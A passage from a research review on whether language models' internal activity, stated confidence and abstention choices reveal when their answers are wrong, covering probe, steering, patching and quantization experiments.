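Failures became harder to predict when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, and its accuracy rose from 86.6 percent at the lowest to 92.0 percent at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A possible explanation is that, with longer reasoning, the outcome depends more on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activity.

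A small neural network used as a probe recovered some of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there, in a form a linear probe can't extract. But these scores are averages over three sets of problems, one with only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of those at the highest setting, so the two it failed could noticeably change the average.

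In a larger test with 2,975 competition problems, the probes predicted the share of the model's attempts that would be correct. As reasoning increased, the linear probe's correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. This suggests that the decline is real and casts doubt on the recovery.

The competition problems also came with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. Probes recovered these ratings very well (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the models' own success rates less well (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, the correctness probe must have picked up something more specific to the model than which problems are hard for everyone, because it predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' actual ratings did at every reasoning setting.

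### Activity during the answer

A probe can also use the activity that a model produces while it answers. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a reader called Gnosis, with about 5 million parameters. It takes the final layer's activity at every token and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and compresses them into a fixed-size summary. It then uses this summary to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They trained Gnosis on answers to about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, without changing the model.

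For answers by Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition maths, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on academic questions. A probe that used only the final answer token scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Gnosis nearly reached its best performance from only the first 40 percent of an answer, even though it was trained on complete ones.

These scores are high, but Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with the models' stated confidence, so the scores don't show that the internal activity held information missing from the models' own reports. It is also unclear how much of the information was found only in the activity. The text of a long solution often contains signs that it has gone wrong, and the activity reflects that text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged only the text, scored 0.90 on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, slightly higher than Gnosis, probably because it had learned more of the facts.

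The version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its AUROC on maths was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. The two models' layers differ in width, so Gnosis presumably used the smaller model's activity while that model processed the larger one's answers. If so, most of the information Gnosis uses is available from the activity of another model that only reads the answer.

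### Better calibration without better ranking

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with models' stated confidence on forecasts of real events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had extra training in forecasting. It received a question with retrieved news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability. The test set had 302 questions, with ten forecasts for each.

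The probe and the model's stated probability ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's calibration error was less than half as large, at 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model was overconfident mainly when it stated high probabilities. Forecasts it rated about 93 percent likely came true 70 percent of the time, and those it rated about 75 percent likely came true 44 percent of the time.

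Sarfati and colleagues see this as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. The failure is mild, because rescaling the stated figures (93 percent to 70, and 75 to 44) would correct much of the overconfidence. Similarly, a patient who says a weak arm has 90 percent of its normal strength, when it has 60, overestimates its strength but still reports that it is weak.

The two scores may contain different information even if their AUROCs are equal, because each might identify errors that the other misses. A direct test would be to combine them. If the combination ranked forecasts better than the stated probability alone, the probe would be adding information that the stated probability lacks.

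Two models without the special forecasting training give better evidence that stated confidence leaves out information present in a model's internal activity. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 0.768 and 0.669. The reasoning available to the probes sometimes already contained a draft answer or a probability, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those cases. The probe still led by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95 percent interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 forecasts were left, and the probe's lead of 0.055 could have been due to chance.

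Probes that used only the activity at the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the written reasoning added very little. All ten forecasts for a question share the same activity at that point, which suggests that the forecaster's probe worked mainly by identifying questions the model tends to get wrong rather than by catching particular bad forecasts.

Some of those questions would be easy to identify without examining the model's internal activity. The model was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the articles named a suitable candidate would therefore rank the forecasts fairly well.

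Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe to check the model's written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time and found 460 cases in which this shifted the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 percent of those cases. They call the probe a "lie detector", but removing the article had also changed the stated probability, and only the written reasoning did not show the effect.

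### What else a probe could be learning

A probe with enough parameters and labeled examples might learn facts about the world and check the answer itself, using the model's activity only as a copy of the text. This is unlikely for a probe made of two averages, which can store few facts. It is harder to rule out for Gnosis, although its trivia test used questions that did not appear in its training.

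Sarfati and colleagues checked for flaws in their procedure by training the same kinds of probe on shuffled labels, so that "right" and "wrong" no longer matched the answers. These probes scored near chance. In the maths experiments, probes trained on activity randomly reassigned to other answers also scored near chance. This suggests that the original scores reflect a real relationship between activity and correctness. But shuffling the labels also breaks any link between correctness and topic, so this control can't rule out that a probe detects only the topic.

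Topic is a serious confound, because a model uses its internal activity to continue the text, and that activity carries a lot of information about the text's subject. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that information about truth is mixed with this domain-specific detail, making it hard for probes to find a consistent pattern. The natural control is to test on new topics, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. Predictors that use only the text, and human difficulty ratings, show how well failures can be predicted without access to the model's activity.

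The way a test set is built can also inflate a probe's score. If researchers take true statements from an encyclopedia and have a model write the false ones, a probe can succeed by detecting the difference in style. *Confidently Wrong* warns that reported progress is very sensitive to such artefacts, and *PARALLAX* (2026) focuses on separating them from genuine detection. Most of the studies here mark a model's own answers as right or wrong, which largely avoids this problem.

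A stricter test would hold the question fixed. If a model answers the same question ten times and is right six times, topic and difficulty are identical, so a probe that still ranks the right answers higher must be using something about the individual attempt. Researchers could also try to predict one model's failures from another model's activity. If that worked just as well, the information would not be specific to the model that failed. Even if a probe passed both tests, researchers would need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information. It would also remain unclear whether the information counts as knowledge.

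### Recall and truth

Most of these tests treat all wrong answers alike. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may complete "was born in the city of" with any plausible place. A model may also complete the phrase with "Chicago" for Barack Obama, because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. In the second case, the model draws on something it has learned, much as it does when it answers correctly.

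The researchers gave 12,293 incomplete factual statements to two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the statement and measured how much the predicted next token changed. If the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as association-driven. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 other errors, which were mostly guesses about unfamiliar subjects.

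| How the LLaMA errors were predicted | AUROC for guesses | AUROC for association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detected guesses very well but did far worse on association-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and only weakly whether the result is true. The last-token probe still scored 0.69, clearly above chance, so the activity may contain some information about truth.

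The sorting method accounts for part of the contrast. By definition, association-driven errors depend on the subject's name about as strongly as correct answers do, so that similarity was guaranteed. But these errors also resembled correct answers in the activity at the name and at the last token, which the researchers had not used for sorting.

The split also explains why a probe's score can depend on the test. A probe's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a probe scored 0.93 on guesses and 0.69 on association-driven errors. Its overall AUROC would be 0.89 if 84 percent of the errors were guesses, as they were for LLaMA, but 0.81 if only half were. Association-driven errors made up about 29 percent of the errors on the most popular subjects and about 1 percent on the least popular, so a probe like this one would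 score higher on a test with many obscure subjects.

Page views did nearly as well as the probes at detecting guesses, which suggests another reading of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results for birth years. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and questions that the models answered with "I don't know" had very low scores. The researchers think their direction reflects confidence. It could equally reflect how often a name appeared in training, which would also transfer well from trivia to people, cities and medals.

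Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a similar sensitivity to familiar material in a small model trained only on Classical Chinese. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to a text's tokens. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high when the text described a real person doing something invented, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying.

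Yet the model did not express more doubt about unfamiliar kinds of question. It used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5 percent of its replies to them, compared with 8.3 percent of its replies to familiar kinds. In the old texts, officials profess ignorance out of courtesy before giving a detailed answer, and the model had apparently learned the custom. Nobody had trained it to report uncertainty, so the result fits the idea that information about familiarity doesn't affect a model's reports without such training. But familiarity with a question doesn't make the answer true, and perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, not from a probe of internal activity.

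### Models with compressed weights

In October 2026, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, took the comparison with stroke patients literally by altering the models themselves. They used quantization, a common way to make models smaller by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256, and a 4-bit weight 16, so quantization rounds each weight to one of the remaining values. They quantized four models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to 8 and 4 bits by several methods.

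Each version was asked whether anything had modified it internally, whether it used quantized weights, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings. The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit versions, such as Qwen3-8B's, reported quantization more often, but the answers of others hardly changed, and the results varied widely between compression methods.

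Some stroke patients become aware of their paralysis when they watch themselves on video. Izawa and colleagues tried the equivalent by having each version of the model answer an ordinary question before they asked about its weights, so that its answer was in its context. This made no consistent difference.

The answers contained almost no trace of the compression. The researchers fed answers from all three versions to the original model and trained a probe on its activity to identify which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Compression was much easier to detect in the models' own activity. When the versions received identical questions, a probe was at chance on the input layer, which was not compressed, and almost perfect immediately after the first compressed layer. Its accuracy stayed above 80 percent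 through the final layers.

The researchers then tried to train models to give the missing report. In one experiment, they taught the original models to judge texts written by the three versions. Accuracy rose only from about 33 to 38 percent when the models saw one text at a time. When they saw a text from each version together, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85 percent of the time but still confused the other two.

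In another experiment, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attached the same adapter to all three versions. Every version received the same prompts, so the adapter could give different answers only by using differences in their internal activity. Accuracy passed 90 percent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 percent on all 80 wordings of the question, including 20 that the adapter had not trained on. As a control, the researchers attached an adapter to three identical copies of the original and trained it to label them 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit, and its accuracy stayed at chance, as expected.

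The model's apparent ability to report on its own condition did not generalise. The adapter had trained on versions made with one compression method, GPTQ. With two other methods, the 8-bit versions all reported 16 bits. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the researchers kept GPTQ and changed only how many weights it rounds as a group. Training on two methods together did not solve the problem. The adapter had learned to name particular versions, not to detect compression in general.

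### Does the trace represent an impairment?

Many of the modified models had hardly any deficit to detect, so the probe's near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that they had detected one. The 8-bit GPTQ versions scored within 0.4 points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, yet the probe still identified them. A model that says it hasn't been modified is wrong about its weights, but if its abilities are unchanged, it isn't overrating them the way a patient who denies having a paralysed arm does.

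Rounding is enough to explain the trace. A given version has the same rounding errors every time it runs, so they tend to shift its activity consistently, and a linear probe can detect a consistent shift even when it is tiny and harmless. Any other small change to the weights might be just as easy to detect. The probe also learned from all three versions side by side, whereas a compressed model has no record of its earlier activity to compare with, and nothing marks its present state as abnormal.

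The adapter's failures support the same conclusion. Compressing Gemma-3-27B to 8 bits with AWQ, one of the methods the adapter had not trained on, lowered the model's scores on both tests by about 20 points. If Gemma followed the general pattern, this badly impaired version reported 16 bits, while almost unimpaired GPTQ versions correctly reported 8. A signal of impairment should instead grow with the loss of ability, whichever method caused it.

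Impaired versions like that one would allow a closer parallel to denied paralysis. Researchers could ask the original and the impaired Gemma the same questions and check whether stated confidence falls along with accuracy. They could also apply a correctness probe trained only on the original to both versions. If the probe's scores fell on the questions that the impaired version now gets wrong, while stated confidence stayed the same, the model's activity would contain information about a real loss that is missing from its reports.

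## Intervening on the signals behind stated confidence

Researchers intervene on a model's activity and check whether its stated confidence changes, because probes can't show whether the model's report uses the information they find. They also need a control, such as the same intervention at a neighbouring token, because any large disturbance might alter the report.

### Features for familiar names

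In the earlier work, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study when a model declines to answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories.

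They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the main unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. For comparison, the researchers also strengthened ten random features at the same layer by the same amount.

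The added activity was about twice the model's normal activity, so the result is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does. A second intervention is more informative about normal operation. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

In 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in which "can't answer" is the default response and recognising a name suppresses it. Either mechanism could produce a confident error when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not.

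### An evaluation stored beside the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer unprompted and retrieve the result when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence categories, and it ended with "Confidence:".

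Activity at a token can't depend on later tokens, so any evaluation at the line break must have formed before the model reached the request for a rating. The researchers intervened at the line break and at the final colon, and used the token just after the line break as a control.

Steering towards high or low confidence worked at the line break and the colon but not at the control token. It worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon.

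The researchers also tried patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. They first replaced the answer's tokens with average values so that the model could no longer assess the answer, and its confidence dropped to the lowest category. They then restored the original activity at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, but restoring the control token recovered none (−1.4 percent). If confidence had fallen from 95 to 5 percent, a recovery of 24.3 percent would bring it back to about 27 percent.

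The line break might have carried the content of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To check this, the researchers swapped the model's activity at the line break between questions. Activity from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence.

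Finally, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked certain tokens from drawing on earlier ones. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking its access to the control token. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21 percent. In earlier layers, the line break depended on the answer's tokens.

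Together, these experiments are good evidence for a stored evaluation, but that evaluation is only part of what produces the stated confidence. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing, overwriting the line break's activity also had no effect on stated confidence, although patching and swapping still worked. The models were also rereading their answers rather than writing them. Kumaran and colleagues argue that both produce the same activity, but this holds only if the text before the answer is the same.

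The stored evaluation contains information beyond the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained another 38 percent. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the answer's average token probability (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

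Probes could also decode both confidence and correctness from the control token, but steering and patching there had no effect, so the model apparently did not use that information to produce its stated confidence.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A report can miss an error even when the activity it draws on contains a perfect sign of it. Suppose that a model's activity has only two numbers, h = (x, y). The first, x, is 1 before right answers and −1 before wrong ones, while y is always 2. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads x and separates right from wrong perfectly. Now suppose that the model computes its stated confidence as

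confidence = 70 + 10(r·h),

where r is the direction that the report reads. The result depends on the angle between r and the probe's direction. The usual measure of this is the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

| Direction the report reads | Cosine with the probe | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
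| (0, 1) | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 100% | 80% |
| (−1, 1) | −0.71 | 80% | 100% |

In the first row, the report is constant although the probe makes no mistakes. Steering along (0, 1) would raise or lower every report equally, which could improve calibration but not discrimination.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that real models resemble the first row. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a question over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer.

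A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself. Qwen2.5-7B's activity has 3,584 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of about 0.02 (1/√3584). The report can track accuracy even when the directions are at right angles. If y were 3 before right answers and 1 before wrong ones, a report that depended only on y would be 100 and 80 percent respectively.

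Miao and Ungar's further checks are more convincing. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent. So the two kinds of information overlap a little but are mostly separate.

They also asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. Here they used differences between averages (high minus low confidence, and high minus low accuracy) instead of probe weights. The cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, and −0.63 when it did both. The joint prompt therefore moved the model towards the third row of the table, where wrong answers get higher confidence.

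The positive figure is compatible with the near-zero cosine between the probes. If a model tends to be confident on questions it can solve, many questions fall in both the high-confidence and high-accuracy groups, which makes the two differences more similar. But the figures of +0.26 and −0.63 come from different layers (21 and 15), so the change at any one layer may be smaller than the gap between them.

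Miao and Ungar call the reversal "reasoning contamination", but the prompt told the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and they measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal may therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from written reasoning.

Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects stated confidence. On maths problems, it moved Mistral-7B's average from 65 percent down to 23 or up to 99. Directions taken from maths problems also changed stated confidence on trivia questions. Miao and Ungar obtained the directions by adding notes to the prompt, some of which told the model to be extremely uncertain. The direction may therefore partly represent obedience to such notes rather than the model's own evaluation.

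### A circuit that raises stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make models express high confidence in wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed.

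The researchers focused on cases in which the true answer sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers, and traced the difference through the connections between the model's components. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, reproduced most of the effect. Cutting them removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for both other sets.

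Substituting the true answer made the models less confident. In a control experiment with Qwen, it lowered the preference by 8.50, measured in the model's raw token scores. A plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase by 8.68. This suggests that the circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave and depends little on whether it is true.

That conclusion applies only to the cases the researchers selected. They left out cases in which the true answer raised the model's confidence. When they analysed these cases separately, the top ten components had none in common with those of the first circuit. The model may therefore also have a route by which the truth of an answer affects its confidence.

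### Words, refusals and numbers

The form in which a model reports its confidence also matters. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out only the white box, the model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue one. In other versions of the task it could answer "I don't know" or rate its certainty from 1 to 5.

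The researchers identified 20 features that were more active in uncertain stories and that pushed the model towards words like "might". They then tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of the report | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by the stronger features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
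| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The features thus affect refusals as well as the words they were chosen for, but hardly affect the ratings. When the ratings were wrong, the model gave "5" an average probability of 95 percent, which left little room for change. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked how confident the model was in "the answer" before the model had given one.

Switching off the same 20 features in correctly answered uncertain stories reduced accuracy from 99 percent to zero, while switching off random features had no effect. Switching off the 20 main certainty features did not make the model less certain. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features has to override it.

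Anthropic's account has the opposite default, in which the model declines to answer unless it recognises a name. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and tasks. Developers train some models to decline questions about things the models don't know, as Ferrando and colleagues note of Gemma 2. This training could make a model decline by default when a name is unfamiliar, but not when it is given a puzzle about boxes.

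When Qwen3-4B wrongly wrote "is" instead of "might", only 43.5 percent of the uncertainty-specific features were active, at about two-thirds of their usual strength. In these errors, the uncertainty signal was already weak inside the model, not just missing from its wording.

### Repairs by steering

Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. The probe estimated the model's chance of solving each question, and they applied the steering strength that produces that stated confidence on average. On maths problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

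The new information in the steered model's confidence reports comes from the probe, which learned from answers marked right or wrong. The researchers could have provided the same information without steering by printing the probe's estimate beside each answer. The experiment shows that they can set the model's stated confidence from outside, but not that the model has begun to use its own information about accuracy.

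Zhao and colleagues intervened only on the ten main components of their circuit and used no probe. When they replaced these components' activity with averages, Llama's calibration error on one set of questions fell from 0.570 to 0.018, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161.

The altered Llama could have reached its low calibration error by stating nearly the same low confidence for every answer. A model that answers 20 percent of questions correctly and states 20 percent confidence every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Milder steering left a larger calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that it preserved more of the distinction between right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROCs, which would show how well stated confidence separated the two. A standard rescaling formula fitted to marked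 answers also reduced the calibration error, to 0.008, without changing the model's internal activity.

### Training self-consistency into the report

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was nearly constant and had an AUROC of 0.554, to report its confidence better. The training target for each question depended on how many times the model answered it correctly in ten attempts, and ranged from 5 percent for questions it never got right to 95 percent for questions it always got right.

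Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions, nearly all with high targets. A model can fit such targets by always stating high confidence, and the trained model did. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

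Cacioli then tried again without the filter, which put the hard questions and their low targets back into the training set. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. In a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the improvement. The reports were still crude. The model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent, and it was right on 22 percent of the answers it rated at 5 percent and 77 percent of those it rated at 95 percent.

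This second result needs replication, because Cacioli changed the plan after seeing the data and trained only one model. Accuracy on trivia again fell by 7.5 points, so the training had changed the answers as well as the reports. The model may also have learned which topics it tends to get wrong, which an outsider could learn from the same marked answers. On a broader knowledge test not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, so the improvement was largely confined to questions like those in training. Similarly, the adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained to report compression failed with unfamiliar methods.

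Before the training, a probe on the model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837 on the same trivia questions. Even the successful version of the report therefore ranked answers less well than the probe did from the model's original activity.

### A bad reading or a different signal

Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as a readout failure, in which the model has good information about its accuracy but does not use it when reporting its confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes instead that reported confidence reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

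In Kumaran's experiments, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In the four models that did not reason in writing, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

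A model that estimates correctness badly could produce the same pattern, even without a separate signal for readiness to commit. Suppose it overrates every answer about a famous author. It will state high confidence in these answers and stand by them, though they are right no more often than its other answers. The overrating then predicts whether the model stands by an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

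Experiments on reasoning models also suggest that stated confidence and commitment are related but distinct. These models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three models with 32 billion parameters. About 87 percent of the models' solutions contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

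The researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the model's activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence. They computed a commitment direction by subtracting activations at earlier proposals of an answer from those at the final proposal. In Olmo 3 32B, adding the confidence direction at a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 points. The commitment direction had about as large an effect on that probability, but it could move stated confidence over a range of only 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.7 for the confidence direction.

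If stated confidence only reflected readiness to commit, intervening on the commitment direction should have changed it more. But final proposals come later in the text than other proposals, so this direction may partly represent how far the reasoning has progressed.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Miao and Ungar's probe used activity from before the model answered to predict how often it would solve a question. Kumaran used activity from just after Gemma 4 31B had chosen an answer to a trivia question. A probe on that activity predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness of the answer with only 0.66. Stated confidence and token probabilities together predicted correctness about as well. A better reading of Qwen's activity could make its reports much more accurate, but for Gemma 4's trivia answers, even a report that matched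 the probe would miss many errors.

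## Experiments on what models choose to attempt, decline or delegate

A model might state 95 percent confidence in nearly every answer yet tend to decline the questions it would get wrong. Its choices would then contain information that its reports leave out, which would count as implicit awareness. Experiments that look for this pattern are the closest counterpart to offering patients a choice between one-handed and two-handed tasks.

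Unlike the guessing rate, this test depends on how much more often a model declines when it would have been wrong than when it would have been right. For a yes-or-no choice,

AUROC = ½ + (W − R)/2,

where W is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declines and R is the share of would-be right ones. A model that declines 60 percent of the former and 30 percent of the latter scores 0.65. One that declines 90 percent of both scores 0.5.

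Researchers can then compare this figure with the AUROC of the model's stated confidence on the same questions. The comparison slightly favours stated confidence, because a graded scale can carry more information than a yes or no. In the simplest bell-curve model, dividing confidence ratings into "high" and "low" at a single cut-off lowers their AUROC from 0.60 to about 0.57.

### Declining to answer

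Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. They call the rescaled probability calibrated confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence categories. In the second round, they gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining.

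When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7 percent of the questions right. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6 percent, answered 30.0 percent correctly and got 13.4 percent wrong. Calibrated confidence predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how closely Wikipedia pages matched it. A 10-point rise in calibrated confidence made the model about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

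In all four models, stated confidence and calibrated confidence each predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). Stated confidence predicted less well whether an answer was right, so the models' choices depended partly on a signal that was only weakly related to correctness.

The published counts allow a comparison of choices with reports. Assuming GPT-4o would have given the same answers in both rounds, it declined 63 percent of the questions it would have got wrong and 53 percent of those it would have got right, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. These figures are approximate because its preferred option changed on 18 percent of the questions.

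| Model | Choice to abstain (estimated AUROC) | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Calibrated confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The choices scored about as poorly as the reports, and both scored well below the token probabilities. The table omits the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, because the paper gives two inconsistent abstention rates for it. Depending on which rate is right, its choices would score either 0.53, the same as its stated confidence, or 0.57, which is slightly better.

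Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma's internal activity contained better information about whether its answers were right, which only its choices used. They trained a probe on the activity just before the model answered, but it predicted correctness slightly less well than calibrated confidence did (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.62). Whatever the probe detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention at about chance (0.51). They conclude that confidence drives the choice, without privileged access to whether the answer is right.

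Something else in the activity did predict abstention, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, but they don't know what it is. The second-round prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the activity may have reflected how odd a set of options looked. Similarly, a patient might avoid a two-handed task because they noticed that the tray looked dirty, and not because of the paralysis.

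### Changing the choice from inside

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activity along a direction. They computed the direction by taking the model's average activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracting its average activity on 25 where the preference was weak. The model abstained less when they added the direction and more when they subtracted it. Across the full range of steering strengths, abstention fell from 66.5 percent to 7.0 percent, compared with about 28 percent without steering.

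The changes were at most 6 percent of the activity's normal size, so the model was probably still working fairly normally. But the researchers had chosen the direction by comparing how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so it is not surprising that the direction changes how often the model abstains. The direction may represent willingness to answer as much as confidence in the answer.

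The researchers' analysis of how the steering worked has a similar weakness. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. A model abstains when that option is the most probable, so this shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain.

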